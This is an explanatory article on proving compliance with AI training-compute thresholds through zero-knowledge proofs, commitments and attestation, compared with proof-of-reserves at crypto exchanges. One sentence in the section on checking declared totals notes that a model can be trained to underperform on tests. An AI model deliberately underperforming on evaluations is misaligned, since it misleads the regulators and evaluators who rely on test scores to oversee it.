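# Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation for showing compliance with AI compute rules

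## What it means to prove compliance and reveal nothing else

A compute threshold is a legal rule that attaches duties to an AI model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication inside a processor. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Enforcement currently relies on self-reporting because regulators have no technical means of checking what a developer claims about its training (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation are two techniques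 by which a developer might show that a training run obeyed such a rule without handing over its records.

The regulator only needs to know whether the total was at most 10^25, but the ordinary evidence would reveal much more. To recompute the total, an inspector would ask for either the number and type of chips, how long they ran and how efficiently, or the model's architecture and the size of its dataset. Developers guard these details, along with the data itself and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the finished model. They also have reason to hide the exact size of the run, since it shows competitors how much they spent. Bringing in an auditor only partly solves the problem. Garg, Goel and colleagues observe in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* that companies may not want to show a model even to auditors, and that the company under audit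 pays the auditor.

Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Here the prover is usually the developer, and the verifier is a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same roles between parties to an agreement. It allows for provers who try to prove their compliance "perhaps falsely", and all the tools below also assume that the prover may lie.

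The prover proves the answer to a predicate, a precise yes-or-no question that both sides fix in advance. "Was the total at most 10^25 FLOP?" is a predicate if someone has defined which operations count, but "Was the training responsible?" is too imprecise to be one. In a brief on the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), "verification" covers a wide range of claims, from the properties of a training run to the results of safety tests. Cryptography can prove only the claims that someone has written as predicates.

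### Fixing the record

Before anyone can prove anything about a hidden record, its contents must be fixed. The basic tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A developer who publishes the hash of a training log therefore cannot swap in a different log later, because its hash would not match.

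A hash alone hides its contents poorly when there are few possibilities. A regulator who held the hash of "2 × 10^24" could hash every plausible figure until one matched. A commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the published value. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give its two properties: the commitment reveals nothing about its contents (hiding), and the prover cannot later open it to show different contents (binding).

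Developers usually commit to a large record with a Merkle root. The developer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash remains. This hash is the root, and it commits the developer to the whole record. To show that an entry belongs to the record, the developer reveals the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. In a log of a million entries, the path is 20 hashes long, and the other entries stay hidden. This makes spot checks possible. In the training protocol of *OVIG* (2026), for example, the company doing the training posts Merkle roots when it has finished and only afterwards learns which stretches of the run it must open, so it cannot alter those stretches to pass the check.

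### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening an entry still shows the entry. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement about the hidden contents is true and conveys nothing beyond its truth. The idea comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, who had presented a shorter version in 1985. Such a proof needs three properties:

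- Completeness: an honest prover with a true claim succeeds.
- Soundness: a prover with a false claim fails, except with a very small probability that the designers can state and lower.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier comes away with nothing except the truth of the claim.

The paper's opening example shows how the last property can hold alongside the other two. For a large number x, y is a square modulo x if some whole number multiplied by itself leaves the remainder y on division by x. Without the factors of x, there is no known quick way to tell squares from non-squares. The prover, who can tell them apart, claims that y is a non-square. The verifier tosses a coin in secret, picks a random z, and sends either z² or y·z² (modulo x) depending on the coin. If y is a non-square, the two kinds of message differ, and the prover names the coin correctly every time. If y is a square, both kinds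 are random squares and the prover can only guess. A guessing prover would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

The verifier knew the coin tosses all along, so it could have written out the entire conversation without the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues base their definition on this idea. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have generated everything it sees from only the fact that the claim is true. They then note that their own example may not meet this definition. A cheating verifier could send the number 42 in place of an honest message, and the reply would disclose whether 42 is a square, which the verifier could not work out alone. They give a repaired protocol later in the paper, and the definition covers verifiers who break the rules. This matters to a developer because the protection has to hold against a regulator who tries to learn more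 than whether the claim is true.

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that a checker could confirm quickly given the right evidence. "This committed log adds up to at most 10^25" is such a statement, with the log as the evidence. Predicates about committed training records are therefore provable in principle, but the proof takes a great deal of computation when the record is enormous. The developer does not need to know the predicate when it commits. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the value of a function of their choosing.

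The back-and-forth of the coin game is inconvenient when many people want to check one claim, so most practical systems let the prover derive the verifier's random challenges from a hash of its own earlier messages. This produces a single file that anyone can check, which partly addresses the worry about auditors paid by the developer. Many systems guarantee soundness only against a prover with limited computing power. Strictly, these systems produce "arguments" rather than proofs, but Balan and colleagues use one name for both, as most people do.

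### Three workloads and a threshold

Suppose a developer trains one model in three workloads of 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the threshold. The developer wants to prove that the total is under the threshold without disclosing the total or the size of any workload.

A Merkle root is no use for the adding, because hashes of numbers do not add up to anything. The Pedersen commitment does. It works in a group, a system of arithmetic in which raising to a power is easy and undoing it is infeasible. Two elements of the group, g and h, are public, and nobody knows which power of g gives h. To commit to a number x, the developer picks a secret random r and publishes

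C = g^x · h^r

The regulator receives one such value for each workload and multiplies the three together. Exponents add under multiplication, so the product is

C₁ · C₂ · C₃ = g^(9 × 10^24) · h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

which is a valid commitment to the total. The regulator has added three numbers without seeing any of them.

The developer then gives a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies between two bounds. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) describes a compact one, designed mainly to hide the amounts in cryptocurrency payments. Such a proof usually covers a range from 0 up to a power of two, because the prover shows that the hidden number can be written in, say, 128 binary digits. A bound like 10^25, which is not a power of two, takes one extra step. The regulator divides g^(10^25) by the product above to get a commitment to the headroom, which is 10^25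 minus the total. The developer then proves that the headroom fits into 128 binary digits. If the total is 9 × 10^24, the headroom is 10^24, which fits. If the total is 1.1 × 10^25, the headroom is negative. Exponents in the group wrap around like hours on a clock, so a small negative number becomes a positive number of more than seventy digits, which does not fit.

A developer over the limit could also exploit this wrap-around by including a commitment to a workload of minus 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the sum back down. Each workload therefore needs its own range proof to show that it is not negative. By the formula of Bünz and colleagues, a 128-bit range proof has 23 elements, usually of about 32 bytes each, so it takes up less than a kilobyte. A developer can combine several range proofs into one that is only slightly longer.

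The range proof shows that the developer knows an opening of the commitment to a number below the limit. Proving only that such an opening exists would be uninformative, because a Pedersen commitment hides perfectly, which means that for every possible x there is some r that would have produced the same C. Proving knowledge is informative because anyone who knew two different openings of one commitment could solve the problem on which the security of the group rests. The developer's secret is therefore safe against any amount of computing power, but the regulator's assurance holds only as long as that problem stays hard.

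At the end, the regulator knows that the three committed numbers are not negative and that they sum to at most 10^25. It does not know the 2, the 3, the 4 or the 9, or how close the run came to the limit. Even a total a thousand times smaller would have given a proof of the same length. The regulator also knows that there were three workloads, because it holds three commitments, though a developer could hide the number by adding commitments to zero. For AI training, this is still a proposal. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) suggests using additive commitments to disclose coarse counters, for instance about export-controlled data, without showing which examples were counted.

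The other way to get the same answer is to use trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. In remote attestation, which a later section covers, the chip signs a statement about which software it has loaded, using a key that can be traced to its manufacturer, and a distant party checks the signature. A chip running an approved counting program could add up the three workloads and sign only the words "at most 10^25". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed design of this kind, in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof casing tracks FLOP and avoids double counting. The verifier then trusts the manufacturer, its key and the casing instead of a mathematical assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged TEEs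 very close to production-ready for a related use, checking that the model under test is the model in service, but left open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough.

### A valid proof about a false record

Suppose the third workload actually took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the true total to 1.1 × 10^25, but the developer commits to 4 × 10^24. The commitments still add up to 9 × 10^24, and the range proofs still verify. Soundness guarantees only that the committed numbers sum to less than 10^25, but the law applies to the compute the run actually used.

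Much more elaborate systems have the same gap. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which deals with proving a model's answers, notes that a cheating prover makes its own commitment to the trace of the computation, so the commitment alone does not guarantee that the trace is the real one. A proof of training, meaning evidence that the committed weights resulted from a stated procedure on committed data, narrows the gap because the developer can no longer simply enter a convenient number. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who makes all the commitments could still fabricate a consistent set of them for "phantom computations". They propose using a device the developer does not control to record the traffic between the machines during training. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further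 and separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. It includes zero-knowledge proofs only as an optional method of evaluation, to adopt if they mature. This separation seems right, because even a completely different proof system would leave open the question of where the record came from.

A record can also mislead when every entry in it is true. Suppose the three figures are accurate, but the developer never commits to a fourth workload of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model. The true total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the proof still verifies. The record lacks coverage, meaning that it does not include everything the rule applies to. Erben and colleagues make the same distinction in legal terms between providers who under-report the compute of a declared run and providers who fail to declare a run at all.

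Cryptography has more trouble with coverage than with under-reporting, because the developer has made no commitment to the missing run, so there is nothing for a proof to be about. Checking coverage therefore requires outside evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses compute accounting, which starts from the computing hardware and checks whether all of its large-scale use went into permitted activities. Doing this in practice is complicated.

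### What "nothing else" leaves out

A zero-knowledge proof protects only what its statement keeps hidden, and whoever writes the statement decides what that is. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers zero-knowledge proofs about trained language models. These proofs hide the weights, but the declared architecture is part of the public input, so the verifier sees it even though the proof leaks nothing in the technical sense. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the architecture private and show the auditor only a hash of it. They acknowledge that an observer could still infer the number of layers from the length of the chain of commitments, and the rough scale of the model from the storage it occupies.

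Even a flawless proof reveals the answer to the predicate, and a series of answers can reveal much more than one. A regulator that learns a total is at most 10^25 FLOP has learned very little. But if it can then ask about 5 × 10^24, and keep halving the interval after each reply, ten questions pin the total down to within about 10^22 FLOP. A developer who wants to keep the exact figure private therefore has to negotiate how many questions the regulator may ask, as well as their wording.

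The time a proof takes to produce can also reveal information. The definition of Goldwasser and colleagues covers what the verifier reads on its tapes, which is the content of the exchange and does not include elapsed time. If longer runs take longer to prove, a regulator who times the proof learns something about the run. A proof's length can reveal information too. Garg and colleagues report a proof of training for a small statistical model, on 250,000 records, that was under 10% of the size of the dataset. Where proofs grow with the data like this, the file size alone would give a fair idea of how much data there was. The range proof in the worked example avoids this problem because its length depends on the 128 digits both sides agreed on, not on the hidden number. Padding every proof to a common length and delivering it on a fixed date can give larger proofs the same protection, but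 the proof for a small run must then be as long and arrive as late as the proof for the largest run the scheme allows.

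## The European Union's training-compute threshold as a claim to be proved

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities is classified as having systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. A range proof can show that a total is greater than 10^25, but the difficulty is deciding which operations "cumulative" and "used for its training" cover.

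The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, although the Commission can amend it through secondary legislation. In an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. Their projections of how many models would exceed the current threshold by August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and they doubted that a regulator could assess so many.

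The term "general-purpose AI model" has its own, lower compute threshold. The European Commission's summary of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives this threshold as 10^23 FLOP, for models that can also generate language or certain other media. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, and that version was still on the Commission's website in May 2026. An earlier working paper had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick in *EU Commission* (2025).

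### What the provider has to tell the Commission

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information needed to demonstrate this. Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the deadline is early because developers allocate computing resources in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues would say the developer knows this once it commits resources to the main run, between a few days and two weeks before the run starts.

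What a company knew, and when, is not a predicate, but a regulator could substitute one by requiring developers to publish a dated commitment to each training plan. The predicate would be whether the plan committed on a given day called for more than 10^25 FLOP. This would establish what the plan contained, but not whether the developer already expected to exceed the plan.

A provider that notifies the Commission is also claiming that its total is above the threshold, the opposite of the claim in the worked example of three workloads, and it has little reason to fake this. A provider below the threshold has nothing to notify, so Article 52 never requires anyone to prove "at most 10^25". Such a proof would be useful mainly when the Commission suspected a provider of failing to notify. Even then it would only remove the presumption, because Article 51 also covers models whose high impact capabilities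 show up in an evaluation and models that the Commission designates on wider criteria. A provider above the threshold may still argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, which cannot be settled by comparing two numbers.

The documentation duty limits what a zero-knowledge proof can keep private. According to Erben and colleagues, Article 53 and Annex XI require every provider of a general-purpose model, above or below 10^25, to record the compute used, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, the relevant parts on request. The Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

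A European developer therefore cannot currently withhold the total and answer such a request with a range proof instead. It could still use a range proof to convince a customer, a foreign government or the public. It could also give the Office the total with a proof that it matches committed records, which would make the figure more reliable but would not keep it secret from the Office.

### Two ways to count

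The first method works from the model's size. A language model trains on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter (each learned number in the model), because the chip multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore

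C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European threshold. The formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the training texts. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of parameters active for each token.

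The second method works from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that the training run achieves. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the standard number format for training. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of this size would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and would pass 10^25 in less than 18 days. At 20% or 60% utilisation, it would perform 1.9 × 10^25 or 5.7 × 10^25 operations in the same 67 days. A developer could therefore easily understate its total by reporting a lower utilisation than it achieved.

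The predicate can leave out utilisation. If the number of chips, multiplied by the time and by their peak speed, is at most 10^25, then the run stayed within the threshold whatever the chips' utilisation. This would suit a small developer, but a larger one would still need utilisation records, since under this calculation the Llama cluster would reach the threshold in about a week. Peak speed also depends on the number format, and halving the number of bits typically doubles it. If a chip used several formats and the records cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed of the smallest format, which overstates the total.

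They prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it reveals less about the model's design and data. They also suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster, since at 100,000 chips some hardware fails roughly every half hour and the individual logs become unwieldy. Averages seem a poor choice for a scheme built on commitments, because a Merkle root can easily commit to a very large log, and an average leaves no individual entries to spot check.

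Even "floating point operations" needs a definition. In BitNet, an experimental design, simpler binary operations and additions replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient for such models might fall from 6 to 0.16, which would put a model with Llama's parameter count and training tokens at about 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. But they derive 0.16 from energy use, not from a count of operations. A predicate would need a published table of weights for each kind of operation.

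### How exact the total has to be

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), an annex to the Commission's guidelines accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The true total in the worked example, where the developer reports 9 × 10^24, could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The regulator has to choose whether the predicate concerns the estimate or the true total. If it concerns the true total, the developer should prove that its estimate is at most about 7.7 × 10^24, because 30% more than that is 10^25.

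The two methods also give different results. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work in which the gap reached a factor of two. They propose that developers report both estimates and compare an average with the threshold. Their main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, over the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, under it. An official could easily correct this slip, but a proof would show only that the developer had correctly computed whichever formula was specified.

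### What belongs in the total

Recital 111 of the Act describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that counts a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their proposal is advice, not the Commission's position, but it shows which rules a programmer could write and which a lawyer would still have to interpret.

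**Synthetic data** is training text generated by another model. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it when the data could be reused for other models. They acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Either rule can be written precisely. For example, "Count every operation the developer used to generate text for this model, including discarded text" needs no judgement, provided that the developer labels its workloads honestly. Including discarded text matters because one developer may keep the best of ten answers and another the best of a hundred. Compute is harder to count for data from outside the developer. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute use. A precise rule would have to count such data as zero operations or as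 a fixed number per token.

**Post-training** covers the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. Compute used to update the parameters in these stages clearly counts toward the total. The amounts vary widely. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such stage of Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and report that all of DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about 20% of the compute budget. But counting only the updates can miss nearly all the compute when a model learns from its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Under the second question of the test, the search for moves also counts toward the total.

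In one common post-training method, a model writes answers, a grader ranks them, and training then uses the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to calculate those probabilities but not the compute used to write the answers, which they regard as reusable. Others could reasonably decide otherwise. In the study's example, calculating the probabilities and training on them take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in total, excluding the compute used to write the answers, compared with 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the original model.

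They would also let developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if these come to less than 20% of the total. A predicate can allow for this by requiring the counted part to be at most 8 × 10^24, which guarantees a total below 10^25 if the omitted part really is below 20%. But the developer would only certify that the omitted part is that small, and a proof about the counted part cannot confirm it.

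Erben and colleagues would exclude **discarded runs**, meaning experiments and abandoned attempts that leave no trace in the released weights. The count would follow the saved versions back from the released weights to the random numbers where training began, and include only the operations along that path. If engineers return to an earlier version after a fault, the work done since that version drops out of the total, although the hardware count still includes it. Models made from several others need further rules. For models merged by averaging their weights, Erben and colleagues count any shared ancestor once and add the rest. For models combined as parts of a larger one, they count only the largest. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then make a model of 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed the threshold. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way. Both rules are precise,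 but deciding which one applies to a new technique requires judgement.

Continuous training has no final compute total. A regulator can still ask whether the running total was at most 10^25 on a particular date, and answering requires no judgement. A proof of this goes out of date as soon as training resumes. Compliance with the duty to notify in advance is harder to prove. Erben and colleagues would tie that duty to the moment a provider commits to a programme that it projects will cross the threshold within a set period, and the projection depends on the provider's assumptions.

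A firm that fine-tunes another firm's model may become the provider of the modified model, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that not every modification creates a new model. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the guidelines' indicative test, under which the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know that figure and the original has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, a modifier who knows the total may use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, and one who does not may use only 3.3 × 10^24. A range proof suits the fixed limit, but proving compliance with the relative limit would require help from the original developer, because only it can open the commitment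 to the original total. Compute is only an indication, so the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk changed significantly, which is a matter of judgement.

### Checking a declared total

In the simplest check in the Joint Research Centre study, the regulator compares a parameter-based estimate of a training run's compute with a hardware-based one, and perhaps with a third based on energy use. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. A smaller gap is hard to attribute to fraud, since estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two.

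They also admit that this check "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting", because the provider supplies all the inputs. Suppose a developer did the Llama run but reported 4 trillion tokens and 17 days instead of 15.6 trillion tokens and 67 days. The parameter method would give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method almost the same, but both totals would be false. An energy figure reduced by the same proportion would also match.

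Records from cloud companies are more promising because the developer doesn't keep them. For billing and monitoring, a cloud company already tracks how many chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. It could sign a record of the chip-hours, and the developer could then prove a bound on the signed amounts without revealing them. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily request cloud records as proof of compliance, though they do not go as far as proposing this scheme. Requiring the records by law would be harder, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The records also tend to give only an upper bound on a run's size, and a developer could split its work among several cloud companies. They are least useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

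Rules that make cloud companies identify their large customers mainly help find undeclared runs. A model's performance can also help check declared ones. Test scores tend to rise with training compute, so a regulator can estimate compute from the scores and look closely at any model that does unusually well for its reported total. The developer doesn't have to reveal any secrets. But an unusually good model may have had better data or a more efficient design, so a surprising score justifies only further questions. A developer can also train a model to underperform on tests.

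### American thresholds and the dispute over compute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a US threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same number. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, falls between the European and American thresholds. Both American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", so they cover some of the computation in designs like BitNet that a count of floating-point operations alone would miss. California also adds the compute of later fine-tuning to that of the original run, whereas the European guidelines compare the two. A developer active in both places would need separate predicates, even if it had committed to only one set of records.

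The order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. This claim is easier to check than a training total because an inspector can count the equipment. A cluster of that size running at its peak would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours.

The main objection to all these thresholds is that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones. She also found no clear scientific justification for either 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues accept much of this but reply that the threshold is meant to pick out the largest models for closer attention, and that the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities warrant it. Compute is also a practical measure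 because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas a regulator can test capabilities only once a model exists.

The reply works as a defence of the law, because the threshold is not the only route to regulation. It is a weaker defence of relying on proofs about compute, since a developer could truthfully prove that a dangerous small model used "at most 10^25", and the proof would be irrelevant to the danger. Erben and colleagues say the threshold would become completely ineffective if developers kept reusing existing models and improving them through post-training that uses little compute, because capabilities would rise while total compute barely increased. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, although DeepSeek-R1's 20% had already surprised them.

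## Proof of reserves at cryptocurrency exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges already publish proofs about company totals. An exchange pools the coins customers leave with it and owes each customer their account balance, but customers cannot see whether the coins are still there. When Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt in 2014, 744,000 bitcoins were missing, and nobody had noticed for years, as Deng and Clark recount in *Xiezhi*.

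A proof of solvency shows that the coins an exchange controls (its assets) total at least as much as what it owes its customers (its liabilities). Exchanges usually call this a "proof of reserves", although strictly the reserves are only the assets.

### A sum tree with four customers

In 2013, the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell proposed that exchanges prove their liabilities with a modified Merkle tree, now known as a Merkle sum tree. Every node has a number as well as a hash, and each parent node's number is the sum of its two children's numbers.

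Suppose an exchange has four customers. Ana has 5 bitcoins, Ben has 3, Chloe has 10 and Dev has 2. Each customer's entry contains their balance, along with a single hash computed from the balance, the customer's identifier and a random number. The exchange pairs Ana with Ben, giving 8, and Chloe with Dev, giving 12. It then combines the two pairs into a root, which contains the total of 20, and publishes the root. Each combined node's hash is computed from its sum and the hashes of the two nodes below it, so the exchange cannot alter a sum without changing the root.

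To check her balance, Chloe needs her own random number and two nodes from the exchange: Dev's entry (2) and the node above Ana and Ben (8). She adds her 10 to Dev's 2 to get 12, then adds 8 to get 20, recomputing the hash at each step. If the result matches the published root, her 10 bitcoins are part of the 20 that the exchange admits to owing.

The exchange could understate its debts by inventing a customer with a negative balance. Inventing customers with positive balances would only add to its debts. Suppose Dev does not exist, and the exchange has given his account a balance of −9. It owes its three real customers 18 bitcoins, but the root now shows only 9. Ana and Ben each see the other's balance and the sum for Chloe and Dev, which is 10 − 9 = 1, so nothing looks wrong to them. Only Chloe would see the −9, so if the exchange knows that she never checks, it can hide half its debts.

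The tree also leaks information. Chloe learns the exact balance of the account next to hers, though not whose it is, and everyone learns the total. Regular proofs would show how the total changes. Exchanges cited these privacy risks as a reason for relying on auditors instead, according to *Provisions*, a Princeton CITP blog post by one of the researchers who set out to remove those risks.

### Hiding the totals

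*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) replaced the visible numbers with Pedersen commitments, the additive kind used in the three-workload example. The exchange publishes a commitment to each customer's balance, with a range proof that the balance is not negative. It privately gives each customer the random number needed to check their commitment. Anyone can multiply the commitments to get a commitment to the total liabilities. The exchange also ties each entry to one customer's username, because otherwise it could show the same entry to two customers with equal balances and count it once.

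The assets are harder to prove privately. The Bitcoin ledger is public, so anyone can look up how much each address holds, but the exchange does not want to reveal which addresses it owns. It therefore hides them in a larger list. Suppose the list contains four addresses holding 15, 40, 10 and 7 bitcoins, and the exchange owns the first and third. It publishes commitments to 15, 0, 10 and 0. For each address, it proves in zero knowledge that the committed number is either zero or the full balance, and that if it is the full balance, the exchange knows the private key, the secret number needed to spend the coins. The product of the four commitments is a commitment to their sum, 25.

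The exchange owes 20, so it has a surplus of 5. It proves that the surplus is not negative by the same method the developer used to prove its headroom under the threshold. Outsiders learn that the exchange can cover its debts, but not that it holds 25, owes 20 or has a surplus of 5. They also learn roughly how many customers it has from the length of the published list, although the exchange can pad the list with empty accounts.

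Dagher and colleagues tested the method with 2 million customers, about as many as Coinbase, one of the largest exchanges, claimed at the time. One machine could produce the proof in a few hours, and it took up less than 20 gigabytes. A customer could check their own balance in under 10 milliseconds. Later designs have made the proofs much smaller. For 32-bit balances, Deng and Clark report a proof of liabilities of less than 10 kilobytes, however many customers the exchange has.

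### What exchanges adopted after FTX

FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022. Changpeng Zhao, the head of its rival Binance, responded by urging exchanges to publish Merkle-tree proofs of reserves, as Fortune (2022) reported. Binance released its own later that month. Jesse Powell, a cofounder of Kraken, called Binance's statement of assets "pointless without liabilities", according to Forkast's *Changpeng Zhao says Binance has ‘no negative balances involved’*.

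Binance later acknowledged two shortcomings in this first version. The root did not show the sum of the balances, because the tree contained only their hashes to protect privacy, and the exchange could have added a fake account with a negative balance. In February 2023 it added zk-SNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. For every account, the proof shows that the balances are included in the published totals, that the account's overall value is not negative, and that the exchange has updated the Merkle root correctly.

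These proofs are cheap to generate. Binance splits its customers into batches of 864, and one server takes about 110 seconds to prove a batch. Binance estimated that 1,000 servers could cover every account in two hours for about $1,000, which is about two thousandths of a cent for each of its roughly 43 million accounts. But each account involves only simple arithmetic, whereas a proof of training has to cover every step of a huge computation.

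The exchange OKX says it switched to zk-STARKs, another type of zero-knowledge proof, in April 2023 (OKX, 2023). It publishes monthly reports, and the one for February 2025 was its 28th in a row. OKX also says it has cut the proof file from 2.55 gigabytes to 598 kilobytes. Zk-STARKs avoid a weakness of Binance's first zero-knowledge version, which needed a pair of keys generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. A regulator adopting a system that needs such keys for AI could not let the developer generate them alone.

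These exchanges hide much less than Provisions does. Binance's proof keeps customers' balances private, but the company publishes its total liabilities for each coin. OKX has published hundreds of thousands of its wallet addresses. In June 2026 a smaller exchange, MEXC (2026), reported holding 12,656 bitcoins and owing customers 4,699. Exchanges therefore offer good evidence that a company can cheaply prove a sum over millions of private entries, but less evidence that companies will use, or that the public will accept, a proof that keeps the total secret.

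### Valid proofs with faulty rules

The new Binance system had a serious bug. Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency*, a review by the security firm Hacken, described it four days after the launch. The program carries running totals from one batch of customers to the next. Before hashing them, it packs three numbers for each coin into one:

total holdings × 2^128 + total debt × 2^64 + price

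Here the debt is what customers have borrowed from the exchange, which reduces what the exchange owes them. The program checked that the first two numbers were within range but did not check the price. A debt of 2 with a price of 3 therefore gave the same result as a debt of 1 with a price of 2^64 + 3. An exchange could give a coin an extremely high price within one batch and restore the normal price afterwards. A single coin in a fake account would then appear to cover almost any debt, and nobody outside the exchange could tell.

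Binance fixed the bug, but Ciattaglia and colleagues warned that nobody could rely on proofs generated before the fix. The proof system had worked as designed, but the program's rules had a gap.

The rule itself created a second loophole. Binance lends to its customers, so it allows a negative balance in one coin if the account's overall value is positive. Enrico Bottazzi, a researcher at Privacy Scaling Explorations, pointed out that an exchange could exploit this with "dummy users", according to ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance's Reserve Audit Mechanism*. Suppose a fake account holds rarely traded coins with a nominal value of $12 million and owes $10 million in bitcoin. The account passes because its overall value is positive, and it lowers the exchange's apparent bitcoin liabilities by $10 million, even if nobody would pay close to $12 million for the other coins.

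Binance responded by counting hard-to-sell collateral at less than its nominal value, as it explains in *Proof of Reserves (PoR) Verification System Upgrade*. This narrows the loophole, but the size of the discount is a matter of judgement. A compute rule that counted some operations at a reduced weight would invite the same kind of manipulation.

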